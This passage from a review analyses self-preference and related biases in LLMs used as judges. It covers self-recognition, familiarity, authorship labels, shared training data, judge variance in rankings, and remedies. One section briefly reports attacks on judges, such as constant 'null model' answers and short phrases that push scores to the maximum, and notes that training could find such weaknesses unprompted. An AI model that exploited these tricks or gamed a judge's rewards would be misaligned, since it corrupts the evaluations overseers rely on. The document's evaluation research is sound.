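The 10.4% figure is too low for some of these judges. It appears to come from averaging the percentage reductions in separate experiments, so a drop from 30.6% to −5.1% counts as a 117% reduction and offsets smaller ones elsewhere. Qwen2.5-72B kept 37% of its original rate on MATH500 and 31% on MMLU, and Llama 3.3 70B kept 36% on MMLU. Larger models tended to keep more of the bias, which agrees with Chen's results. Roytburg and colleagues say their findings complement the earlier work rather than contradict it.

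The baseline may also remove some real bias. The matching rule doesn't exclude other models from the judge's own family, so if a Qwen judge favours another Qwen model's wrong answer, that preference is subtracted as an ordinary mistake. There are also few cases for the strongest models. The MATH500 result for Qwen2.5-72B comes from only 20 examples, and its original rate of 54.1% is far below the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported. The difference may be partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged voting probabilities, while Chen and colleagues counted verdicts.

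With the new baseline, reasoning before the verdict reduced self-preference in some judges but seemed to increase it in the Qwen models, so it no longer looks like a reliable remedy. Part of the improvement that Chen and colleagues found may therefore have come from better judgment in general.

### Pairs of equal quality

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compare answers that are about equally good, so that differences in quality should matter little. Twenty models answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. Two benchmark judges, GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Two answers to a question counted as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

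Each of the twenty models then compared its own answers with other models' equally good ones, in both orders. It also judged pairs in which neither answer was its own, and the researchers designated one answer in each of these pairs as the target. The bias is:

β = share of pairs in which the judge chose its own answer in both orders − share in which it chose the target in both orders

The table shows seven of the twenty judges.

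| Judge | Chose its own answer | Chose the target | Bias |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +0.307 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +0.226 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +0.152 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +0.035 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +0.024 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −0.151 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −0.229 |

Eight of the judges significantly favoured their own answers, nine significantly favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear bias. The direction of the bias mostly depended on the judge's developer. Both Gemma and both Qwen models favoured themselves, while none of the three Llama or three Kimi models did. The claim that LLM judges prefer their own answers is therefore a poor generalization about the models of 2025, at least on these questions.

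The controls for quality are reasonable but imperfect. The two benchmark judges' scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the 0.25-point threshold for calling two answers equal. Three human experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the automatic method's on 79.8% of pairs. The researchers chose difficult cases for this check, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher, but some "equal" pairs probably differ in quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5's negative result could mean that it underrates its own answers, or that the benchmark judges overrated its answers, which were then paired with better ones.

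A similar problem affects the two Gemma models. Yang and colleagues say they excluded the benchmark judges' model families from the test, but Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, one of those judges. If Gemini overrated Gemma's answers, the other models' answers that were treated as equally good were actually better, and Gemma's preference for its own answers was even less justified than the figures suggest.

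The subtraction also corrects for less than the researchers claim. They write that it removes general preferences for style or length, because these also affect the judge's comparisons of other models' answers. But the target is equally likely to be either answer in a pair, so a preference for long answers helps it in half of the pairs and hurts it in the other half. The target's score is therefore about half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever the judge's preferences. Subtracting it corrects for position bias, but a judge that likes long answers and also writes them will still appear to prefer itself. The measure shows that a judge favours its own answers over equally good ones, but not that it does so because they are its own.

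### Do more capable judges show less bias?

A judge that chooses at random would show no self-preference, so Yang and colleagues also tested whether each model could tell good answers from bad ones. They used 100 pairs per model in which the benchmark scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models chose the better answer at least 80% of the time. Six of these favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured other models' answers by more than 0.08, and three fell in between. The researchers call the six that favoured their own answers "Machiavellian judges", although their test can't detect the intention this name implies.

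They also found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. DeepSeek-V3-0324 wrote some of the best answers and showed almost no bias, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 also wrote good answers but strongly favoured them. Capability evidently doesn't guarantee fairness, but the test can't rule out a trend because the thirteen competent judges all scored between 81% and 87% on the easy pairs, and differences that small could be largely due to chance.

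Some of the other seven are hard to interpret. DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, two large reasoning models, did barely better than chance on pairs with obvious differences in quality. The prompt for measuring bias asked for a single letter, which may have interfered with models that normally reason first. The breakdown by type of task isn't reliable either, because two of the paper's tables give different figures. For text generation, the reasoning version of Qwen3-235B has a bias of 0.86 in one table and 0.336 in the other.

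### Judging one quality at a time

To reduce the bias, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose between the two answers separately on each of the five qualities. The answer chosen on at least three won, and the judge still saw each pair in both orders. The idea is that a judge's preference for an answer's overall style may affect how it rates everything else. A familiar format should have less influence on a question such as "Which answer is more accurate?"

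The researchers tried this on four models that strongly favoured themselves: LongCat-Flash-Chat, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the 12B and 27B versions of Gemma 3. The bias fell by 31.5% on average, and the judges remained about as good at recognizing clearly better answers. However, LongCat-Flash-Chat's bias fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have averaged a reduction of less than 20%. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first was less effective and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

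The method needs only a new prompt, though longer verdicts cost more. It didn't eliminate the bias in any of the four models. The researchers didn't apply it to the judges that undervalued their own answers, so nobody knows whether it would make those judges fairer or make them undervalue their answers even more.

### Self-recognition

The most intuitive explanation for why a judge would favour its own answers is that it recognizes them. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* by fine-tuning models (training them further on a small number of examples) to change how well they recognized their own text. The fine-tuned models were much better at recognizing their own summaries, including on datasets they hadn't trained on. The researchers varied the fine-tuning task and found a positive linear correlation between how well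 a model recognized its own text and how much it preferred that text.

The researchers changed how well models recognized their own text and saw the models' preference for it change too. This is better evidence than a correlation between ready-made models, which differ in many ways, such as size, that could affect both. The researchers also report that the confounding factors they checked couldn't explain the correlation between recognition and preference.

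But fine-tuning may have increased recognition and preference together without one causing the other. Training a model to pick out its own summaries teaches it to use the features that distinguish them, such as sentence length or the choice of details, and it may then give those features more weight when judging quality. The experiment also can't show that a judge without this training uses recognition when it compares two answers. Panickssery and colleagues call their results initial evidence.

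Roytburg and colleagues reran the summary tests with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The two judges gave their own inferior summaries a probability of 47% to 50%, and gave other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 points more, so any bias was against their own output. Without that comparison, the first figure would look like a serious self-preference. The results suggest that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo had little self-preference on these tasks for recognition to explain, but they don't refute the correlation, which concerns fine-tuned models. One weakness is that the test relied on GPT-5, which comes from the same company as both judges, to determine which summaries were inferior.

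### Familiar text

A judge could also favour its own text without recognizing it. A language model writes by choosing words to which it assigns a high probability, so its own answers are usually predictable to it. If it rates predictable text more highly, it will favour its own answers and any others that resemble them.

Perplexity is a measure of how predictable a text is to a given model:

Perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(wᵢ | earlier words) )

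N is the number of words or word pieces in the text, and p(wᵢ | earlier words) is the probability the model assigns to each one given those before it. Perplexity is 4 if the model gives every word a probability of 1/4 and 20 if it gives every word a probability of 1/20, so lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found significant self-preference in GPT-4. They also found that LLM judges rated low-perplexity texts significantly higher than people did, whether or not the judge had written them, so recognition of their own text cannot be the whole explanation. The researchers conclude that judges show self-preference because they prefer familiar text.

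Predictable text may also be clearer, and if people had rated it just as highly, there would be no reason to call the judges' preference a bias. Perplexity could still be a proxy for something else that judges rate higher than people do, such as a conventional structure or a cautious tone. To show that predictability itself causes the higher ratings, researchers would have to vary it while keeping these other features the same, which is about as hard as lengthening an answer without changing its content.

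### Judging choices instead of prose

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided differences in wording by having models select sentences instead of writing them. They gave ten models a list of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, style, character or setting for a story. Each model picked 20 as the most useful for a single story, and repeated this task 30 times. The ten included leading models of spring 2026, such as Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

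The selections still reflected the models' tastes. Given a selection, a simple classifier correctly identified the model that had made it 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. The ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence and two other qualities, without being told which model had made each one.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings, with the largest differences for Kimi K2.6 (1.09 points) and GPT-5.5 (0.86). Grok 4.3 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B rated their own selections significantly lower. Nearly every judge rated Kimi K2.6's selections highly, so its own high ratings of them are not clear evidence of self-preference.

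To account for this, Chae and colleagues fitted a statistical model that adjusts for how strict each judge is and how good each model's selections are. The remaining self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges and 0.003 points without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which gave almost everything the same one or two scores. Although leaving out judges after seeing their scores can bias a result, the researchers again found no significant effect when they kept all ten and let the size of self-preference vary between judges.

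Chae and colleagues regard this as evidence against the familiarity explanation. Each model made characteristic choices, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet it didn't favour them. This argument is only partly convincing, because Wataoka and Takahashi's explanation concerns how predictable a text's wording is, and the researchers had written all the sentences in advance. The experiment shows that a judge can evaluate its own choices fairly when its style is absent, as we would expect if style caused self-preference.

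### Stated authorship

The same researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated about equally, one its own and one from another model. They labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of the labels were false. Labelling a selection as the judge's own, rather than another model's, raised its average rating by 0.43 points on the seven-point scale. Who had really made the selection had no significant effect on the rating.

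All ten judges rated selections higher when they were labeled as the judge's own than when they were labeled as another model's. Six judges rated selections higher than before under the "own" label and lower than before under the other label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings of work labeled as their own, GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings of work labeled as another model's, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but lowered its ratings of work labeled as its own by less.

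Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with 90 research proposals that the models had written and a separate model had rephrased in a uniform style. The label again affected the ratings, but less. On a ten-point scale, it raised the overall rating by about 0.2 points and the novelty rating by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility rating by 0.12. If the label only made the judge favor its own work, it would presumably not have lowered the feasibility rating. The label may instead shift ratings toward how people often describe ideas from language models, as creative but impractical. Both this explanation and the researchers' suggestion that the labels have the same effect as self-recognition are speculative.

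Labels can affect a judge even if it doesn't recognize its own writing, but they can't explain self-preference in ordinary blind comparisons, which have no labels. They matter when the set-up reveals who wrote an answer, such as when a developer has a model write, criticize and improve a draft in one conversation. A developer can test for this effect by presenting the same draft as someone else's work and comparing the scores.

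### Shared training data

A judge may also favour a model that learned from it. Suppose a company trains model B on thousands of example answers written by model A. B will pick up some of A's phrasing, its way of organizing answers and perhaps its mistakes. If A later compares B with an unrelated model C, B has an advantage, even though A is not judging its own output. *Preference Leakage* (2025), by Dawei Li and colleagues, treats this as a form of contamination, similar to including test questions in a model's training data.

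Preference leakage is easy to miss because the judge and the model under evaluation can have different names and come from different companies. It also fits the familiarity explanation better than self-recognition, since a judge can find B's answers predictable without mistaking them for its own. A direct test would train two copies of one model, one on answers from judge A and the other on answers from judge D, and have both judges compare the copies' answers. If each judge favoured the copy trained on its own answers, differences in quality couldn't explain both preferences.

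Most evaluators can't run this test, because companies rarely publish full details of their training data. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that even reserving one model family for judging may not remove the bias, because different models are trained on overlapping text.

### Judges of image captions

The best evidence here on preferences between related models comes from judges that read images. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) had twelve models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several smaller open models, write one-sentence captions for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written reference captions and once without, producing almost 1.3 million scores.

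Some judges score more generously than others, and some models write better captions, so the researchers adjusted the scores in two steps. They first rescaled each judge's average scores to the same mean and spread, then did the same with the twelve scores that each model's captions had received. The adjusted score measures how a judge's score for a model's captions compares, in standard deviations, with the other judges' scores for the same captions.

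All twelve models rated their own captions higher than the judges did on average, both with and without reference captions. If each model were equally likely to overrate or underrate its own captions, all twelve would overrate them only about once in 4,000 tries in either condition. InternVL2.5-8B, a small open model, had the highest self-preference score, at 3.02 with references. GPT-4o had one of the lowest, at 0.55. Showing the judges the human-written reference captions didn't consistently reduce self-preference. Without them, GPT-4o's score rose to 1.08, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 2.64 to 1.84.

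These scores measure how unusual a judge's rating of its own captions is, not how many points self-preference adds. If the other judges agree closely about a model's captions, even a small difference produces a high score. The maximum with twelve judges is about 3.3, so InternVL2.5-8B was almost alone in how it rated its own captions. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a perfect score to its own caption for a picture of some wood, although the caption mistook the wood for beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other judges scored that caption lower than they usually scored captions.

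The consistent self-preference that Koyama and colleagues found contrasts with Yang and colleagues' results, in which more judges undervalued their own answers than overvalued them. The two studies tested different models for self-preference and used different tasks, and either difference could explain the contrast. They also measure quality differently. Yang and colleagues rely on two judges that took no other part in the test, while Koyama and colleagues compare each judge with the whole group, including itself.

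Koyama and colleagues also tested a weighted combination of GPT-4o and four open models. GPT-4o scored its own captions at 1.08, while the combination scored them at 0.23. InternVL2.5-8B scored its own at 3.03, and the combination scored them at 0.34. The combination agreed with human ratings slightly more than GPT-4o did on one dataset and slightly less on another. Its weights were set using more than 26,000 human ratings, so this result doesn't show how a simple average would perform. The combination also scored LLaVA-OneVision's captions well below average (−0.90), even though that model was one of its members.

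### Preferences within model families

Four of the twelve models in the caption study build on versions of Qwen. They mostly favoured one another, with positive scores in nine of the twelve pairings where one of them judged another's captions. Only one other group of four models from the study had more positive scores.

LLaVA-1.5 also favoured two later models in its family, with scores of 1.40 for LLaVA-NeXT and 1.30 for LLaVA-OneVision. This may be because the later models were built partly from earlier ones. LLaVA-NeXT reuses some of LLaVA-1.5's training data and the component that connects its image reader to its language model. LLaVA-OneVision was trained partly on image descriptions written by a version of LLaVA-NeXT. Nothing indicates that LLaVA-1.5 wrote the shared data, so this isn't quite preference leakage, but it shows how one model's tendencies could pass to another even when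 the judge wrote none of the training examples.

Family bias is harder to separate from quality than self-preference is, because models from one family may be good at the same tasks. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies it with judges that never score their own output, so any effect must come from the relationship between models. It also records the probability each judge assigns to each answer, to check whether familiarity accounts for the preference. Earlier work it reviews found family bias after adjusting for answer quality and when judges used detailed scoring criteria. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate a judge's preference for its own answers from its preference for those of related models.

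Some of these preferences are between models from different companies. In the caption study, OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-VL2 strongly favoured each other. Koyama and colleagues suggest that the two may share training data or standards for a good caption, but they can't check this because the companies haven't disclosed enough about their training. Unrelated models can also make the same mistakes, so the fact that a judge comes from a different company is weak evidence that its verdicts are independent.

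## Why the bias of a single judge is treated as a central problem

An evaluator who doubts a judge's result can collect more verdicts from the same judge. This makes the result more precise, but if the judge is biased, it will be precisely wrong. To see why, write each verdict as a sum:

v = q + b + e

In the model verdict = q + b + e, q is the real difference in quality between two answers, b is the judge's bias toward one side, and e is noise that is zero on average. Averaging n verdicts shrinks the noise in proportion to 1/√n but leaves b unchanged.

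Suppose people prefer model A to model B in 48% of comparisons, so B is slightly better. The judge's bias adds 5 percentage points to A's win rate, so the judge prefers A in 53%. With n comparisons, the standard error of the judge's win rate, or the typical size of its random error, is √(0.53 × 0.47 / n).

| Comparisons | Standard error | 95% interval around 53% | Chance that A comes out ahead | The same chance with an unbiased judge |
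| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 43.2% to 62.8% | 73% | 34% |
| 500 | 2.2 points | 48.6% to 57.4% | 91% | 19% |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 51.6% to 54.4% | over 99.9% | 0.2% |

With 500 comparisons, the interval still includes 50%, so a careful evaluator would call the result inconclusive. With 5,000, the same evaluator would confidently report that the worse model is better. The larger sample reduces the typical total error only from 5.5 points (√(5² + 2.2²)) to 5.0.

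Collecting more verdicts from the same judge does not change its bias. Asking about the same pair again averages out the randomness in the judge's answers, and adding new questions averages out both that randomness and luck in the choice of questions.

### Effects on rankings

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, measured how much a benchmark score depends on the choice of judge. Five models answered the 80 MT-Bench questions ten times each, and the same five models scored all the answers from 1 to 10. If one randomly chosen judge scores m answers to each of n questions, the variance of a model's average score is:

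Variance = σ²_question / n + (σ²_answer + σ²_rest) / (n × m) + σ²_judge

The first term comes from differences between questions, and the second from differences between a model's answers to the same question, plus noise in the scoring. The last comes from differences between the judges' average scores, and it doesn't shrink with more questions or answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, with one answer per question, the first two terms add up to about 0.015 and the judge term is 0.427. The choice of judge accounted for more than 94% of the variance for all five models.

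Much of this variance doesn't affect rankings, because it includes differences in strictness that apply to every model. The judges' scores, with one answer per question, show both kinds of difference:

| Model that answered | Qwen 2.5 7B as judge | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 |
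| GPT-5.2 | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 |

As judges, Gemini gave an average score of 9.0 and GPT gave 7.6. That difference alone wouldn't change the ranking, but the judges also disagreed about the gaps between models. Claude put Gemini 2.7 points ahead of Qwen, while Qwen gave Gemini and itself the same score. Three models came first or tied for first under at least one judge, not counting Qwen's tie in its own scoring.

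Zhu and colleagues then repeatedly drew one judge at random and compared its ranking with the ranking from all five judges. The top model was different in 51% of the draws. This figure makes single judges look worse than they are because the top two models were nearly tied, with Gemini averaging 8.75 and GPT 8.72 across the five judges in the table. Even with all five judges and the same total number of calls, the top model changed in 27% of the draws.

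On MindEval, a test of conversations about mental health, Claude led by about half a point on a five-point scale. A single judge drawn at random picked a different leader only 20% of the time, because only one of the five judges, Qwen, ranked another model first. The choice of judge therefore matters most when the leading models are close. The study can't detect a bias that all five judges share, because it uses their average as the reference.

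A bias toward one company's models is more harmful than general leniency. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate that the GPT-4 judge on MT-Bench gives OpenAI's models a bonus of 0.411. If this is in log-odds, as is usual for such statistical models, the bonus turns an even match into a win rate of about 60%. Correcting for the judge's biases substantially changed the estimated abilities of the models being judged, without any new data. However, the original MT-Bench data included only two OpenAI models, so the bonus could partly reflect something else those two have in common.

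### What average agreement can hide

Evaluators often justify their choice of judge by how often it agrees with people. But the agreement rate doesn't show which model the judge's errors favour. Suppose people compare models A and B on 1,000 questions and prefer A on 480 of them. A judge that disagrees with them on 150 questions has an agreement rate of 85%, whether its errors mostly favour A or mostly favour B.

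| People chose A, judge chose B | People chose B, judge chose A | Agreement | A's win rate according to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 75 | 75 | 85% | 48% |
| 50 | 100 | 85% | 53% |
| 0 | 150 | 85% | 63% |

The judge's agreement is 85% in every row, but its reported win rate is correct only in the first. The second row has the 5-point bias from the earlier example, so a judge can look as good as a human rater by agreement and still rank the two models wrongly.

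*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) found a much larger bias in an evaluator that had agreed well with people in its original setting. The researchers used it to compare newer stories by reasoning models with stories by ordinary ones. The evaluator preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people preferred it in 55.2%. On the DeepSeek pairs, people leaned toward V3, the ordinary model, while the evaluator chose R1, the reasoning model, 95% of the time.

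All five configurations combined in this evaluator had the same preference, so the bias didn't come from one unusual judge. Familiarity probably doesn't explain it either, because the reasoning models' stories had higher perplexity for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges. The evaluator's earlier agreement with people didn't predict how it would treat the new models.

### Verdicts as training rewards

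A small bias in the judge can have a large effect when its verdicts serve as training rewards. The judge scores the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. If the judge gives slightly higher scores to confident answers, the model becomes more confident over many rounds, for as long as confidence raises the score.

Gu and colleagues don't test their warning that training spreads a judge's biases. They also note that researchers have done too little to check judges that label large datasets, where an error would reach the most training examples.

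The surveys' best evidence is indirect and comes from attacks on judges. In one study they cite, a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every question achieved high win rates. In another, openings such as "Thought process:" were often enough to get a positive verdict. Haitao Li and colleagues describe short phrases that raised scores to the maximum whatever the quality of the text. These phrases, which researchers had found using small models, also worked on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. Training also searches for high scores, so it could find similar weaknesses without anyone looking for them. But these attacks don't show how often that happens, and most of the judges were older models.

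### Changes of judge

Gu and colleagues' objection to avoiding self-judging, that the best available judge may be the model under test, has probably become weaker as more companies produce capable models. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared ten judges and found a different winner on each of three pairwise tests:

- GLM-5.1 was the most accurate on LLMBar, a set of pairs designed to mislead judges, at 90.0%.
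- MiniMax-M2.7 led on PandaLM, a general test, at 85.7%.
- mimo-v2-pro led on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, at 74.2%.

An evaluator therefore often has several good judges to choose from. The problem remains when a new model is much better than all the others at a task, because the weaker judges may not recognize its improvements.

Replacing the judge also makes results harder to compare. If a model's score rises, the new judge may be more accurate or just biased in a different way. A larger judge is not always better. Moving from Qwen3's 1.7-billion-parameter version to its 32-billion version raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 67.8%, but accuracy on PandaLM fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.9%.

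A judge's judgments can also change when a provider updates the model without telling users. Gu and colleagues refer to extensive evidence for this but cite none in the passage, and their example of a model's March and June versions is hypothetical.

Yang, Hou and Yang provide some evidence against large changes between model releases. Across four successive MiniMax releases, from M2 to M2.7, accuracy on the pairwise tests never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one release to the next, and none of the changes was statistically significant. But accuracy can stay the same while the bias changes. The share of LLMBar verdicts that depended on the order of the answers ranged from 11.7% to 14.7%, and the newest release had the highest share. These were announced releases, so the results don't show what happens when a provider changes a model without changing its name.

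Drift can distort a leaderboard even when it affects all models equally. If an update makes a judge half a point more generous, models scored after the update gain half a point over those scored before it. Evaluators can check for this by regularly rescoring a fixed set of old answers. They can also use their own copy of an open model, which no provider can change.

### How the surveys describe the problem

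The three general surveys all describe bias as serious and unsolved, but none of their lists of challenges has a separate entry for reliance on a single judge. They also differ in how strongly they put the problem:

- Gu and colleagues write that judges show clear biases even when their verdicts match people's. They conclude from their own tests that common remedies are "not fully effective", although they also recommend swapping the answers and taking a majority vote over repeated judgments. Combining several models, they write, can reduce the "potential biases of a single LLM evaluator".
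- Haitao Li and colleagues call research on judge biases "relatively underdeveloped" and say that these biases make fair and reliable judging difficult. Their warning about single judges is conditional, since they write that one model may introduce biases "if not properly trained". They list several remedies for position bias but say that remedies for distraction bias remain underexplored.
- Dawei Li and colleagues write that bias and vulnerability to attack "significantly compromise fairness and reliability". They also say that the results of a single judge may be unreliable because of inherent biases. They cite existing remedies, but want more research on the root causes and point out that few studies have added human review.

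The surveys therefore support the claim that bias is an important open problem. The stronger claim that the choice of judge can outweigh all the random error in a benchmark comes from later statistical work, such as that by Zhu and colleagues.

### When a single judge is good enough

Judges agree with people about as well as people agree with each other on some tasks but not others, so this agreement only partly answers the concern about bias. GPT-4 reached that level on MT-Bench when ties were left out. Yang, Hou and Yang report a kappa of 0.620 for the best judge on a set of technical questions, compared with 0.562 for people. On PandaLM, the best judge reached 0.753, compared with 0.920 for people. *SecRespond* (2026) tests how AI agents respond to computer break-ins, and its scores from three judges and a security expert differed by at most one point for 98% of the items checked. This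 suggests that large errors were rare, but there was only one expert, and small errors in favour of one model could still add up.

High agreement with human raters is enough to compare two models if the judge's remaining errors don't favour either one. An evaluator can check this by comparing each model's win rate under the judge with its win rate under human raters, instead of reporting one agreement figure for all models.

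Another reply is that people are biased too. Gu and colleagues accept this, and Haitao Li and colleagues note that people also favour answers because of their position or length. A judge that shares users' preference for long answers is appropriate when an evaluation is meant to predict what users will choose, but that preference is still an error when the evaluation is meant to measure correctness.

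Human biases also differ from person to person, so they partly cancel out in a large group, whereas one model's verdicts all share the same bias. In the study of stories, individual annotators' preferences varied widely, while the LLM evaluator favoured reasoning models almost uniformly.

The strongest reply is that a bias equal for all systems leaves the ranking intact. If q_A and q_B are the true qualities of two systems and b_A and b_B are the amounts the judge adds, the judge puts A first when:

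(q_A − q_B) + (b_A − b_B) > 0

If the judge adds the same amount to both systems' scores, the bias cancels out when the scores are compared. If the amounts differ, the order changes only when the difference favours the worse system and is larger than the gap in quality.

Several recent benchmarks fit this description. The three judges in *SecRespond*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro, differed in strictness but not in how they ranked the models, and none noticeably favoured its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) had two judges rate explanations produced with four models:

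| Model that produced the explanations | Score from the GPT-5.4 judge | Score from the Gemini 3.1 judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Claude | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Qwen | 0.28 | 0.27 |

The Gemini judge scored three of the models 0.07 to 0.10 points higher than the other judge did, but it did not score Qwen higher. Its relative bias was therefore uneven, but only Claude and Gemini, which were almost tied, swapped ranks.

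Whether judges differ only in strictness or also in how they rank answers can depend on what they are judging. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 score the same answers from finance agents. Their rank correlation was 0.944 for the accuracy of one kind of answer, and their average scores differed by 0.037. For the citations in another kind, the correlation was −0.056, so the two judges' rankings were almost unrelated.

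High correlations between judges can also be misleading. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between pairs of judges and concludes that the judges rank consistently. But these correlations are between scores for individual answers. Two judges can largely agree on which answers are good and bad while one of them scores a particular system slightly too high, and that small difference can change which of two close systems ranks first.

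Equal leniency also causes problems when the score itself matters, for example if a model must give safe answers 98% of the time before release. It can make differences harder to see, too. Thakur and colleagues modelled their 2024 trivia judges as giving the correct verdict with probability P_c and otherwise calling the answer correct with probability P₊. The measured accuracy of a model whose true accuracy is a is then:

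Measured accuracy = P_c × a + (1 − P_c) × P₊

For Llama 2 70B, P_c was 0.66 and P₊ was 0.99. At those values, two models with true accuracies of 80% and 60% would score about 86% and 73%. The order is still right, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 13, so an evaluator would need roughly twice as many questions to detect it.

The ranking is therefore safe when the same judge scores every system and the gaps in quality are large compared with any favouritism. Large gaps also help because judges disagree mostly about texts of similar quality, a finding by Brocai and Becker that *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites. But the same paper cites a proof that bias can change a ranking even when the judge is highly accurate.

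### Requirements for a solution

To solve the problem, researchers would first have to know the direction and size of the bias for each system they compare, but tests for bias can mislead. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) made small surface changes to texts, such as adding informal fillers, and counted how many verdicts changed. Informal wording changed about 12% of a Llama judge's verdicts and about 2% of a GPT judge's. Expressions from regional varieties of English had almost the same effect as social-media fillers. A researcher who tested only the regional expressions might conclude that the judge was biased against one group of speakers, when it was reacting to any departure from standard written English.

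The correction would also have to cost less than human rating. In the example of A and B, about 2,400 human verdicts would be enough for a 95% interval around 48% to exclude 50%. If the evaluator instead used human verdicts to measure the bias of a judge that agrees with people on 85% of pairs, measuring it precisely enough would still take about 1,400, even if the judge's verdicts were free and unlimited. That saves about 40% of the human verdicts, and *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* cites a proof that the saving can't exceed half when the judge is no more accurate than the systems it evaluates.

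Larger savings are possible only if evaluators can reuse one measurement of the bias, so the bias also has to be stable across new tasks and models. The evidence on this is discouraging. Soumik warns that a correction tuned to one provider's judge may not work for another's, because length bias varies between model families. Norman and colleagues found that a judge's rank among the 21 they tested could change by up to 14 positions between benchmarks. They also found almost no length bias in any of the 21 under their pairwise prompt, so correcting these judges for the older judges' preference for long answers could introduce an error.

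## Attempts to correct a single judge by prompts, repetition and training

Swapping the order of the answers addresses only position bias, and length regression addresses only length bias. For other biases, an evaluator who relies on one judge can change the prompt, repeat the judgment, train the judge, or have a second model check its verdicts.

### Gu and colleagues' experiment

Gu and colleagues tested ten judges and several common remedies because few researchers had checked whether the remedies work. They used two datasets. LLMEval² has 2,553 questions, each with two answers and a human verdict, which can be a tie. EvalBiasBench has 80 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other is designed to appeal to a biased judge. It covers length bias, concreteness bias and four biases that the surveys' lists leave out:

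- Empty reference: the user asks for a summary but forgets to include the text, and the judge prefers an answer that invents the text to one that asks for it.
- Content continuation: the judge prefers an answer that continues the user's text to one that does what the user asked.
- Nested instruction: the user's text contains a question of its own, and the judge prefers an answer to that question.
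- Familiar knowledge: the judge prefers a well-known fact or saying to an answer that fits the question.

The judges evaluated the pairs in both orders at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. The table shows some of the results, in percent, for models released between late 2023 and early 2025. The last three columns show how often the judge chose the correct answer.

| Judge | Agreement with people | Same verdict in both orders | Length | Empty reference | Nested instruction |
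| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 61.5 | 80.3 | 91.2 | 65.4 | 70.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54.7 | 68.8 | 20.6 | 23.1 | 58.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.5 | 63.5 | 64.7 | 69.2 | 45.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 50.7 | 38.9 | 20.6 | 65.4 | 45.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.4 | 59.8 | 26.5 | 53.9 | 37.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 56.3 | 59.1 | 50.0 | 42.3 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Thinking | 60.8 | 76.8 | 94.1 | 50.0 | 83.3 |
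| o1-mini | 60.2 | 76.7 | 91.2 | 53.9 | 75.0 |
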